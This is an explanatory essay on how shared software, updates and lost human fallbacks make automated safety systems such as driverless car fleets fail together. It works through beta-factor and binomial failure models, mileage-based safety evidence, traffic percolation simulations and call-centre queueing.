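# Dependence on automated safety systems and the risk of many failures at once

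## The argument and the terms it uses

An automated safety system is a machine that prevents harm by acting, blocking or permitting without waiting for a person's decision. Examples include driverless-car software that brakes and steers on its own, a filter that keeps malicious traffic away from a website, and a proposed gun with software that decides whether it may fire. Engineers can ask how often a single copy of such a system fails. When a whole population relies on the same system, it also matters how many copies can fail together and who is left to help.

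Suppose a thousand drivers each make one serious mistake, each on a different day. The causes differ (a text message, black ice, a bad night's sleep), and each time an ambulance goes out while the other 999 people drive as usual. Now suppose the same people are in cars that all run one program, and a flaw in it takes effect at eight on a Monday morning. There may again be a thousand crashes, or only three hundred, but they all happen within an hour, in a town that has enough ambulances for two or three crashes.

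Written out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. A population adopts one automated safety system.
2. The copies share code, data, updates or a network.
3. A fault in what they share reaches all of them.
4. People have meanwhile given up their fallback, meaning whatever takes over when the system fails: a driver, a manual override, a simpler program or a remote helper.
5. So harm that used to come scattered over people and days comes together.

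The argument does not include an estimate of how often many systems fail at once, so someone could accept the first four premises and still think such an event is too rare to worry about. The premises are also less certain than they appear when listed.

Premise 1 describes a monoculture, in which most users rely on the same program or near copies of it. Accuracy alone doesn't require this, because many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a paper on machine learning theory, cites earlier work by Black and colleagues on this "Rashomon effect". Price and convenience seem likelier reasons for everyone to use the same model.

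Premise 3 does not automatically follow from premise 2 either. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) used standard algorithmic fairness datasets to test whether decision-makers who share components also give bad outcomes to the same people. Sharing training data reliably had that effect, but sharing models gave mixed results that depended a good deal on how each user had adapted the model. The study concerns decisions about people rather than brakes, but it suggests that systems that share a part do not necessarily fail together.

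Updates are a more direct route. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) works through a fleet of software agents that write and deploy code on top of one underlying model. A bad update to that model degrades every agent's judgement at once, and adding more agents does not average the cost away. Among the remedies the paper lists is staged release: sending an update to a small part of the devices first and widening it only if no fault appears. Companies already do this with risky code, according to Luu, in *Reading postmortems*, a survey of companies' written accounts of their outages. They are much less careful with configuration changes, which alter a program's settings and leave its code alone, and these cause a disproportionate share of the worst outages. (Luu warns that published accounts are not a representative sample.)

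Premise 4 probably varies most from case to case. In WBUR's *Why do systems fail* (2019), the systems researcher David Woods argues that small problems occur constantly in large systems and that people step in before the problems grow. He calls people "the key source of resilience". If he is right, a population that automates a task and then forgets how to do it loses a safeguard that never appeared in the failure statistics, because it prevented the failures. But many systems keep a fallback. Hackaday's *Why do self driving cars keep causing traffic jams* (2023) notes that many prototype driverless cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, so somebody can drive a stranded one away.

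### Three patterns

An isolated fault is a failure whose cause is confined to one device, such as a worn sensor in one car. A shared failure, which engineers call a common-cause failure, is the failure of many devices from one cause. These failures can follow quite different patterns over time.

The most dramatic form is simultaneous failure, in which the shared failure affects many devices within the same minutes or hours. An everyday example is a power cut that stops every lift in a district. Software can also cause simultaneous failure. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of automation and nuclear risk, describes a 2007 malfunction in which eight F-22 fighter jets lost their navigation, fuel subsystems and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line.

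A latent shared defect is a flaw that is present in every device but appears at different times, whenever the triggering situation occurs. If a satnav map has one wrong road on it, for example, drivers can end up at the same dead end one by one over months, and each may put it down to bad luck. The F-22 fault hit several jets at once because they crossed the International Date Line together. If they had crossed singly, in different weeks, the same flaw would have appeared in one jet at a time.

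Two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX aircraft fit this pattern, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, relied on a sensor reading and could push the nose down when the reading was false. In each crash, an isolated sensor fault set off a defect that every aircraft of the type carried. The fallback, returning control to the pilots, also failed. DSHR's Blog (2019) counts 24 successive times that the software did not hand control back, and the pilots' training had not prepared them to take over anyway.

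Phantom braking is a less certain example. A self-driving car brakes hard for no obvious reason, and the car behind may run into it. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* reports that it happens in cars from many manufacturers, and that a car can behave differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun. It is hard to tell from the symptom whether all these cars share one defect or have different defects that cause the same behavior.

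An attacker can also reuse some weaknesses on every copy of a system. A thief who learns to forge a hotel's master key can open all its rooms. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* notes that security researchers have shown they can remotely disable or take control of a car's steering and brakes, and a method that works on one car may well work on the rest of the model line. An ordinary latent defect might surface car by car over ten years, but an attacker chooses the timing and can exploit a flaw in all the cars in one afternoon.

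### When the safe response is not safe

Automated safety systems make two kinds of error. A wrongful block stops an action that should have been allowed, as when a car brakes on an empty road or a gun will not fire for its owner during a break-in. A wrongful pass allows an action that should have been stopped, as when a car drives on towards a pedestrian or a gun fires for a thief. Designers can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

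When a device can't tell what to do, designers tend to prefer that it block the action. Driverless cars make a safe stop when they cannot go on, and regulators speak of a minimal risk condition. The two common versions are pulling off the road and stopping in the lane. The National Academies' *Driverless motor vehicles not yet ready for prime time* cautions that neither is always the safest option and that a human driver might find a better one.

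That caution applies to a single car. Calling a stop "fail-safe" assumes that everything around the car still works, so other drivers can steer round it and someone can come to fetch it. If five hundred cars stop in their lanes within the same ten minutes, a fire engine may have no way round. Driverless taxis have since stopped like this in San Francisco and Wuhan, in varying numbers. Hackaday describes support staff travelling out to recover stalled vehicles, but an operator is unlikely to keep one such person per car. Letting the cars carry on would hardly be better, since wrongly allowing a thousand actions at once is worse than blocking a thousand.

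Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, runs a program that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* traces an outage to this program, which was meant to protect customers but ended up hurting them. In effect, the outage was a wrongful block on a very large scale.

Copies of an automated system can also cause trouble when none of them has failed. Educated Guesswork discusses cars that kept using a resident's driveway for three-point turns. One car doing this would be a small nuisance, but all of them did it and queues formed, by which point the turn may not even have been their quickest route.

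### Scale and correlation

A count of four hundred failures in a year doesn't show whether they had one cause or four hundred. The count can rise through scale alone, meaning that there are more users but each user's risk is unchanged. If one device in ten thousand fails each year, a million devices will produce about a hundred failures and ten million will produce about a thousand.

Correlation measures how much the devices tend to fail together, on a scale from 0 (one device's failure doesn't change the chance of another's) to 1 (all fail or none does). Suppose the ten million devices keep the same individual risk but have a correlation of 1. Then all ten million fail together once in ten thousand years on average, and no device fails in any other year. The long-run average number of failures per year is the same, but the number varies far more from year to year, by an amount the variance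 formula gives exactly.

Critics of algorithms sometimes confuse scale with correlation. O'Neil (2016) blamed scale for turning harmful scoring systems from local nuisances into "tsunami forces", and told the story of Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom one firm after another turned down. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) retell it in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. Behm's problem was correlation, because every firm he applied to used the same hiring algorithm and a second application gave him no fresh chance. A thousand firms, each using a different algorithm, would have operated at the same scale but might have treated him quite differently.

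Crashes among human drivers are also correlated, since an ice storm or New Year's Eve brings many in one night. Devices can fail together without sharing a part. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* includes a theorem in which agents that share no technology still carry some joint risk, because they respond to the state of the system around them. Splitting the fleet into separate domains reduces that part of the risk slowly. At the paper's rate, halving it takes four domains. The fair comparison is therefore between a lower correlation for human drivers and a higher one for devices, and the size of the difference has to be measured.

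### Early statements of the worry

By 2009, writers on computer security were already using the comparison with farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop; Hedden and Raghavan cite Birman and Schneider from that year. A version about cars appeared in the comments on patrissimo's *Individual Rationality Is a Matter of Life and Death*, a post of 21 March 2009 on the forum LessWrong about personal decision-making, not automation. One commenter, citing friends at a robotics lab, claimed that driverless cars could already be far safer than human drivers. Others asked for data. American roads had 37,248 fatal crashes in 2007, about one for every 81 million miles, and a commenter used this rate to calculate that driverless cars would need to travel about 244 million miles without a fatal crash to support the claim with 95 per cent confidence.

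The thread then reached the present argument. Someone objected that AI has strange failure modes. The answer was that humans do too, and that the cars need only be better than humans, not perfect. The reply to that was that human failures "don't occur all over the country simultaneously at 3:27pm on Wednesday". Though a joke, this identifies the right variable, which is whether failures happen at the same time. The mileage calculation misses it because it covers only ordinary crashes. A fleet could drive 244 million miles without incident and still carry a fault that kills many people on one day in twenty years. *Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022) raises much the same concern, that engineering for reliability may yield AI systems that are almost always safe but still fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

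Academic work approached the problem through hiring and lending. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group of decision-makers can do worse by all adopting one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what any of them used alone. This can happen without an outage or sudden shock. But the result concerns choosing among candidates, which a brake does not do, so it applies to safety devices only by analogy. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, borrow the term "systemic risk" from financial regulation, where it refers to the breakdown of a whole system as opposed to its parts. Widespread reliance on a single model is the first of their four levels of such risk, and one of their criteria is collective harm that exceeds the sum of the individual harms.

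### The case for the shared system

The reply in the 2009 thread, that the machine need only be better than people, is much harder to dismiss once numbers are added. Suppose that 2007, with 37,248 fatal crashes, was a typical year, and that a shared program would prevent half of them. Suppose also that once a decade a common failure caused 10,000 fatal crashes in a single day, which would be unprecedented. Over ten years the country would still have about 176,000 fewer fatal crashes. These inputs are invented, but the program would still prevent more fatal crashes than it caused even if they were considerably less favorable. Someone who rejects the program because of that one day is accepting far more deaths because they are spread out over time.

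A shared program is also easier to repair. A driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving, but engineers who find a flaw in a shared program can fix every copy with one correction, and the flaw may be easier to find. Hedden and Raghavan make a related point about hiring, where a single algorithm might make discrimination easier to detect and remove because the outcomes trace back to one ranking. Their main defence of monoculture applies less well to roads. They argue that when the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without under one algorithm as under many. The number of crashes is not fixed, so every car in a fleet could crash on the same morning, or none could. Surfing Complexity takes a view close to the reply on protective software in general. Even in its analysis of the Cloudflare outage, it holds that such subsystems help much more than they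 hurt.

The strength of the reply depends on whether "half" is accurate in "prevented half of them", and human drivers are safer than the yearly death toll suggests. Scientific American calls the frequency of serious crashes in the United States already remarkably low, and a rate of one fatal crash in 81 million miles is hard to beat. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier, 2025) includes a warning that the safety of driverless cars may never be certain, so regulation will have to adapt as evidence comes in. Schneier also notes that people treat a death caused by a computer differently from one caused by a human driver, and expects this to change with experience.

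Fast repair also carries a risk. A channel that can deliver a correction to every car by the evening can deliver a new fault just as quickly. Releasing updates in stages limits how many cars a fault reaches at first, but it also delays the correction for most of the fleet.

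## How likely separate and shared failures are

Suppose each of the N devices in a fleet fails on a given day with probability p, and the failures of any two devices have correlation r. Let Xᵢ equal 1 if device i fails that day and 0 if it doesn't. The number of failures that day is S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N.

Each X has an average of p. Averages add however the devices are connected, so the average of S is Np, whatever the value of r.

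The spread around that average does depend on r. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, which for a single device is p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the variances of its N terms plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different terms, and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. The covariance of two devices is the probability that both fail, minus p². Dividing it by p(1 − p) gives the correlation r, so each pair adds rp(1 − p) to the total:

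Variance of S = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)rp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the usual "give or take" around an average.

### A million devices

Suppose a million devices each fail on one day in 10,000, so an average of 100 fail each day. If they fail independently (r = 0), the standard deviation is 10, and a repair service that could handle 130 failures a day would rarely fall short. If they always fail together (r = 1), the average is still 100 but the standard deviation is about 10,000. All million devices fail on the same day about once in 27 years, and none fail on other days.

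A correlation as small as 0.01 gives a standard deviation of about 1,000, a hundred times the figure for independent failures, because the variance formula multiplies r by N − 1. Even a correlation of one in a million, which is too small to detect by watching two devices, doubles the variance here.

When failures are correlated, a larger fleet barely reduces the variation in the number of failures relative to the average. If failures are independent, the standard deviation falls from 10 per cent of the average for a million devices to 1 per cent for a hundred million. With a correlation of 0.01, it is about ten times the average at both fleet sizes.

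The value of r also depends on how long we watch the fleet. Suppose there is an even chance that all the devices share a flaw that will make each fail once, each on its own random day in the coming year. Over the year the correlation is 1, because either all the devices fail or none does, but over a single day it is only about 0.001. Someone who compares daily figures can therefore mistake devices with a latent shared defect for nearly independent ones. Engineers have not settled which period to use. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides, collect definitions from several industries and report that none has won general acceptance in almost five decades. The nuclear definition requires failures "simultaneously or within a short time interval", NASA's covers a whole mission, and one from 1980 gives a plane's time in the air as an example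 of the period.

### The common-cause share

Nuclear engineers met this problem inside single plants. A reactor has duplicate pumps and valves so that one can fail without harm, but the duplicate is of little use if the same cause disables both. The beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen credit to K. N. Fleming in 1975, splits the failure rate of one unit, λ (failures per hour), into an independent part and a shared part:

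λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

Here β is the common-cause share, the fraction of a unit's failures that come from causes which strike all the units together.

For example, a pipe might have two identical valves, either of which can shut it, and each with about a 1 per cent chance of failing unnoticed between inspections. With β at 5 per cent, the standard approximation puts the average chance that both are out of action when needed at about 0.00003 from independent failures and 0.00025 from shared ones. A third valve would make the independent part negligible but would not change the shared part. So beyond the second valve, money is better spent on separating the valves or making them different than on buying more.

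The same split applies to the million devices. With a common-cause share of 1 per cent, the daily chance of an event that takes out the whole fleet is one in a million, or about one such event every 2,700 years. The correlation is almost exactly equal to β when p is small, so the standard deviation of the daily number of failures is about 1,000. But someone who kept records for ten years would have a 99.6 per cent chance of seeing only ordinary days, with about 99 failures each, give or take 10, and would then probably conclude that the devices fail independently.

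To estimate β from plant records, an engineer first divides the number of failures by the part-hours of operation (the number of parts times the hours each one ran) to get λ. The engineer then uses the event reports to work out β, the fraction of unit failures that had a shared cause. If one type of pump had 200 recorded failures, and 10 of them came from events in which a single cause disabled all the pumps in a group, β would be 5 per cent. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, describes this as the original method. It identifies 20 versions of the model and dates the earliest to 1974. The alpha-factor model, a widely used relative, also starts from an observed ratio of shared to independent failures. O'Connor and Mosleh note in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model* that the US nuclear regulator supports it with a database of such events.

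When there are too few records to estimate β, engineers use checklists. R. A. Humphreys published one in 1987 for marking a design on eight points, including physical separation, similarity of the units, staff training and written procedures. The marks add up to a β of 30 per cent for the worst possible design and 0.1 per cent for the best. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions that give a β between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the logic unit, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and for the parts that act, such as valves. In the million-device example, a β of 0.5 per cent means one total failure in about 5,500 years, and a β of 10 per cent means one in about 270 years.

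These numbers rest on much judgement. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the standard's questions are ambiguous and its scores look arbitrary. Still, Humphreys's weights give some idea of how much a shared program raises β. A fleet in which every car runs the same software would get the worst mark for similarity. Even with perfect marks on the other seven points, its β would be about 3.6 per cent, nearly all of it from similarity. Humphreys had duplicate equipment in a plant in mind, though, so applying his weights to cars is only an analogy.

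β is also a ratio, which makes it easy to misread. If engineers make the million devices' own parts ten times more reliable and leave the shared program alone, β rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. The fleet is safer than before, with about 11 failures a day on average instead of 100, and total failures are exactly as frequent. A low β may simply mean that the parts break often.

### When a shared failure strikes only some units

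The model's main weakness is its assumption that every shared failure disables every unit. In practice, Rausand and Lundteigen note, often only some of the units fail. The error hardly matters for a pair of valves, but it grows with the number of units. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that the original model predicts lower reliability than engineers have observed in systems with many duplicate units.

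The binomial failure rate model, from 1977, drops this assumption. Shocks arrive at random, and in each shock every unit fails independently with probability q. The lecture slides' example has three units and a q of 0.2, so all three fail in 0.8 per cent of shocks and at least two fail in 10.4 per cent. In a fleet of a million units, the same q would mean about 200,000 failures per shock and practically no chance that every unit fails.

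The consequences for the million devices are large even if the common-cause share stays at 1 per cent:

| Share of the fleet that each shock disables | Time between shocks | Devices failing in each shock | Correlation over a day | Standard deviation of daily failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,700 years | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 270 years | 100,000 | 0.001 | 320 |
| 1% | 27 years | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100 |
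| 0.1% | 2.7 years | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 33 |

In every row, shared causes produce an average of one failure a day. Which row is worst depends on whether harm grows faster than the number of failures and whether a rare large loss should count for more than its average. An estimate of β alone doesn't show which row a fleet is in.

Estimating q is also hard because it requires records of shocks that disabled nothing. A bad update that every car happened to survive is unlikely to produce an incident report. In the model, each shock also disables nearly the same fraction of a large fleet, whereas a real fault might disable every car with last month's software and no others.

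Another extension, the multiple beta-factor model, adds a separate probability for each further unit that fails. One Norwegian method based on it assumes that once two units have failed from a shared cause, a third has a 50 per cent chance of following. Under its correction factors, the chance that all six units in a group fail is 15 per cent of the figure for a pair. These values are expert judgements about small groups of components and give no basis for estimating the equivalent figure for a million cars.

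### Miles and days

If an event has probability x in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − x)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for x gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without an event, 3/n is therefore the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability. If the probability were any higher, n trials would produce at least one event more than 95 per cent of the time.

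The LessWrong commenter of 2009 in effect used this rule to get 244 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, made the argument famous. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial and took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the benchmark. Driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they did no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

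That was the easy case, since it assumed a perfect record. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really were 20 per cent safer than people, a test with an 80 per cent chance of showing this would need 11 billion miles, or about five centuries with the same hundred cars. The distances were manageable for less serious events, at 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes, again assuming none occurred. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone and would need other methods.

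RAND's 400-year figure assumed a fleet of a hundred cars, which now looks too small. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, called the figure "just silly" and pointed out that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher, answered that RAND had asked how to justify mass use before it begins, which is harder than judging a fleet already on the road. Both points seem right. A large fleet does eventually drive enough miles to provide evidence about ordinary crashes.

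Miles driven without a death provide little evidence about shared failures. For isolated faults, each mile driven by one car is roughly a separate trial. For a failure of the whole fleet, the trial is closer to a day, because on any given day all the cars run the same software, use the same network and have the same date on their clocks. A million cars driving 30 miles a day cover the 275 million miles in RAND's test in just over nine days. If nobody dies, the fleet meets the test for its death rate, but the record contains only nine trials for fleet-wide failures, too few to rule out a rate of one every three days.

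Three years without a fleet-wide failure contain 1,095 clean days, which gives an upper bound of about 0.0027 failures a day. Those three years therefore cannot rule out a rate of one failure a year. Ruling out one a decade takes thirty clean years, and confirming the million-device example's rate of one in 2,700 years would take more than 8,000. The size of the fleet does not affect these figures. Counting hours instead of days does not help either, because the bound per hour is 24 times lower but a year has 24 times as many hours as days. Someone who worries mainly about updates could count each monthly release as a trial, but three clean years would give a bound of about 8 per cent per release, which is again roughly one failure a year.

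Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that the days are independent and equally likely to expose a flaw. If a flaw takes effect only on 29 February, three years without a failure may not have tested it. The F-22s had presumably flown many hours without trouble before they crossed the date line.

Engineers can learn some of what they need to know from smaller shared failures. If a typical shock disables 0.1 per cent of the fleet, as in the last row of the table, there is about a two-in-three chance of seeing one in three years. Several companies could also pool their records, so that ten fleets watched for three years would count as thirty fleet-years. Pooling works only if the fleets fail separately and at similar rates, and researchers have to measure how often different programs fail together.

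### Starting from what engineers already believe

RAND's calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. Bayesian methods start from a degree of belief about the failure rate and revise it as evidence arrives. But a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify such detail. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use a method they call conservative Bayesian inference. They ask the assessor for much less, for example 90 per cent confidence that the car meets its design target, and then use whichever belief compatible with that statement gives the most pessimistic result.

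If the design target is a death rate a hundred times lower than the human one, someone who starts with 90 per cent confidence needs about 69 million miles without a death to become 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as people, according to the paper's formula. RAND's figure is 275 million. The paper's figure is lower because 90 per cent confidence means odds of 9 to 1 and 95 per cent means 19 to 1, so the driving only has to roughly double the odds. Someone who started at 50 per cent would need 273 million miles, close to RAND's figure, and someone who started at 95 per cent would need none. Strigini, a co-author of the paper, makes much the same point in the mailing-list thread. He recalls that he and Bev Littlewood found in 1993 that test flights before certification add almost nothing to a claim that an airliner will have less than one accident in a billion hours.

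The formula also works with days in place of miles. An engineer who is already 90 per cent confident that fleet-wide failures happen less than once in a thousand years could claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that they happen less than once in ten years after about seven and a half years without one, instead of thirty. But the engineer needs evidence for the initial 90 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest thorough verification of simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, together with the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. That plan is at least workable for cars' everyday hazards, but there are few comparable systems to consult about failures of an entire fleet, and most have existed for only a few years.

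Road conditions also vary, which a single failure rate doesn't show. A car driven mostly on quiet roads can have a low average failure rate that no longer applies when it moves to a busy city. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, gives each type of condition its own failure probability per mile and separately estimates how often each car encounters that condition. A car's overall failure rate is the sum of these probabilities, weighted by its mix of conditions. The manufacturer estimates the failure probabilities from the fleet's pooled miles, and each car estimates its mix of conditions from its own trips.

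In one of Popov's invented examples, the initial estimate for the first type of condition is about 6.6 failures per 1,000 miles. Seven miles without a failure in one car lower the estimate only to 6.5, but 127 such miles across the fleet lower it to 4.7. The manufacturer could then issue warnings only for cars whose usual trips have become too risky, instead of recalling all of them. For isolated faults, this is a clear improvement on using a single failure rate. But Popov assumes that the outcome of one mile doesn't affect the next, so the method doesn't separately model an event that stops every car at once.

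Weather alone can also widen the spread considerably. Suppose half of all days are wet and the million devices fail three times as often on wet days as on dry days. The average is still 100 failures a day, but the standard deviation is about 51 instead of 10. Anyone who estimates a common-cause share from daily counts needs to adjust for the weather first.

### After an update

All these methods are hard to apply to a system that keeps changing. Chambers (2025), in the same *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread, takes the strictest position, arguing that changing even one line of code invalidates any safety claim based on operating hours. His example is the Cloudflare outage of July 2019, when a single faulty firewall rule took down a large part of the web.

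Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a way to give an old safety record partial weight when conditions change. In their example, a car has driven safely through a winter, and an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter driving situations without a failure then count for about as much as 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable remains. The car's software doesn't change in the example, and the researchers leave software updates to future work.

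Chambers's rule seems too strict for isolated faults. A new route planner doesn't make wheel sensors wear out faster, so miles driven before the update still count towards the sensors' failure rate. The rule is closer to right for fleet-wide failures, since an update can introduce a shared flaw that wasn't there before.

A clean record can also mislead if the tests resemble one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns that wrongly assuming independent tests can make reliability claims dangerously optimistic, although in some cases the assumption makes little or no difference. It also finds that a system with no failures can warrant less confidence than a system with some. This can happen because a long run of successes may be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same easy case. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically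 Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derives cautious bounds for an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent.

The records may also lack the necessary detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can overrule a car's driving software. They find that when logs count the monitor's errors without separating wrongful blocks from wrongful passes, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the logs cautiously. A log that omits the time and cause of each failure would create a similar problem for estimating β, because an assessor couldn't distinguish a hundred failures caused by one update from a hundred caused by separate worn parts.

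Salako and Muhammad also describe work by Bishop and colleagues that ties the size of a fleet to the evidence collected so far. A company starts with few cars, computes a cautious forecast of failure-free operation over a limited period, and adds cars as the forecast improves. This suits shared failures fairly well, because a failure-free day with a thousand cars gives about as much evidence about them as a failure-free day with a million, and a fault that disables the whole fleet disables only a thousand cars. The exception is a fault that appears only at scale, such as a control centre that can handle calls from a thousand stranded cars but not from a hundred thousand.

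## Why failures at the same moment do more harm

Once more cars are stranded than a control centre can help, each further failure does more harm than the earlier ones. When harm grows faster than the number of failures in this way, bunching failures raises the average harm as well as making it vary more from day to day. If every failure did the same harm, timing would affect only that variation, and a thousand failures on one day would do the same total harm as one a day for a thousand days.

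Suppose the harm done in a day equals the square of that day's failures. One failure does 1 unit of harm, ten do 100, and the thousandth alone adds 1,999. The average harm is then the square of the average number of failures plus the variance. For the million devices that average 100 failures a day, this is 10,100 units a day if they fail independently. With a correlation of 0.01, it is about 1,010,000, a hundred times as much harm from the same average number of failures.

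The square is an arbitrary choice, and real harm is unlikely to follow a single curve throughout. But there are at least two reasons to expect that, over some range, each additional stopped car adds more harm than the one before. Stopped cars can block streets, and they can occupy the people who would otherwise help.

### Blocked streets

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Physical Review E, 2019), Skanda Vivek and colleagues at Georgia Tech and the company Multiscale Systems estimated how many internet-connected cars hackers would have to stall to paralyse Manhattan. Although the study is about an attack, a bad update that stalled those cars would block the streets in the same way.

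The researchers first simulated one multilane road, using existing models of how drivers change speed and lane, and brought some of the cars to a sudden stop. Thomas explains in *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt* that they used percolation theory to predict how likely the traffic was to stop flowing. This branch of physics studies when scattered pieces join into a path across a material. Here the pieces are stalled cars, and the road closes when they block every lane or leave gaps too awkward for other drivers to get through.

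A simplified version shows why the number of lanes matters. Divide a 200-metre road into 25 rows with room for one car per lane, and let q be the chance that any one space holds a stalled car. If the road has L lanes, a row closes with probability q^L, and the road stays open only if every row does:

Chance that the road closes = 1 − (1 − q^L)^25

On a three-lane road, raising q from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the number of stalled cars but raises the chance of closure about sevenfold, from about 2.5 to 18 per cent. A single stalled car closes a one-lane road, so more stalled cars on the same stretch have no further effect on closure.

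In the researchers' percolation model, Manhattan's street network broke into pieces at 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane. Thomas puts this at about 30 per cent of the cars on the road in the middle of the day. Georgia Tech's own account, *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), gives 20 per cent at rush hour, when the streets hold more cars. People might still inch around a few blocks, but nobody could cross town. Stalling just 10 per cent of rush-hour cars would be enough to stop emergency vehicles getting through traffic quickly.

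In the model, cars stall at the same moment in random places. It leaves out jams that spill into neighbouring streets, panic, people walking in the road and attackers who choose where to strike, all of which the researchers expect to lower the number of cars needed. They also expect cities without Manhattan's grid to do worse, since drivers there have fewer alternative routes. Other omissions would raise that number. A driverless car that reaches the kerb before it stops blocks less of the road than one that stops in its lane, and tow trucks would eventually clear some of the rest. Jesse Silverberg, one of the researchers, concedes that 30 per cent would be hard for a hack to achieve, although he points out that a few manufacturers make many of the city's cars. Robotaxis alone fall far short of these shares. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has 3,000 vehicles in its entire fleet,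 according to Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*.

Later simulations follow the jam as it spreads. Vivek (2020), in *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks*, simulates a small grid of 80 one-lane roads. Blocking one road cuts about 6 per cent of drivers' routes, and blocking forty cuts about 90 per cent. The initial harm therefore grows more slowly than the number of blocked roads. By Vivek's formula, the fortieth road adds only about half a percentage point, because most of the routes through it are already cut. But cars keep arriving, and every 25 that get stuck fill another road, so even one blocked road eventually jams the whole grid, though later than forty would. Vivek, Yanni and colleagues likewise find, in *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, that a low share of stalled cars causes serious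 gridlock if they stay long enough.

Cities handle vehicle breakdowns every day, presumably because someone removes the car before the jam spreads far. The speed of clearing is therefore critical, but Vivek's model leaves clearing out. When he applies the model to Boston's morning rush hour, using routes inferred from phone records, stopped vehicles fill half the city in two to four hours. Jayaratne, Kamtam and colleagues (2024), in *A simulation framework for automotive cybersecurity risk assessment*, list the absence of emergency crews and of traffic jams that existed before the attack among the limitations of this line of work. The two to four hours are best read as the time available to clear the roads.

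Where failures happen can matter more than how many there are. Almost 80 per cent of the Boston routes pass through the busiest 5 per cent of junctions. In *Resilient by Design*, Boeing and Ha (2024) simulated disruptions in more than 8,000 urban areas and found severe effects when they removed the junctions that carry the most routes. Even one car can do harm if it stops in the wrong place. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists a report from Austin of a driverless car that stopped near a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew.

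None of these simulations covers a fleet of driverless cars that all stop at once and then request help. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Silwal, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models self-driving cars, but the false information in its simulations is fed to a single car or a platoon.

### Overloaded helpers

Suppose stopped cars call for help λ times a minute, each call takes a human helper s minutes, and c helpers are on duty. On average A = λs of them are busy. The Erlang C formula, a standard tool for staffing call centres, gives the chance P that a caller finds every helper busy:

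P = W / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(c−1)/(c−1)! + W), where W = (A^c/c!) × c/(c − A)

The average wait is Ps/(c − A). As A approaches c, the divisor shrinks towards zero and the wait grows without limit.

With ten helpers and five minutes per call, the centre can handle 120 calls an hour. If calls arrive at random and vary in length in the way the formula assumes, the waits are:

| Calls per hour | Average wait |
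|---|---|
| 72 | 8 seconds |
| 96 | 1 minute |
| 108 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 114 | 8 minutes |
| 144 | 12 minutes longer with each hour that passes |

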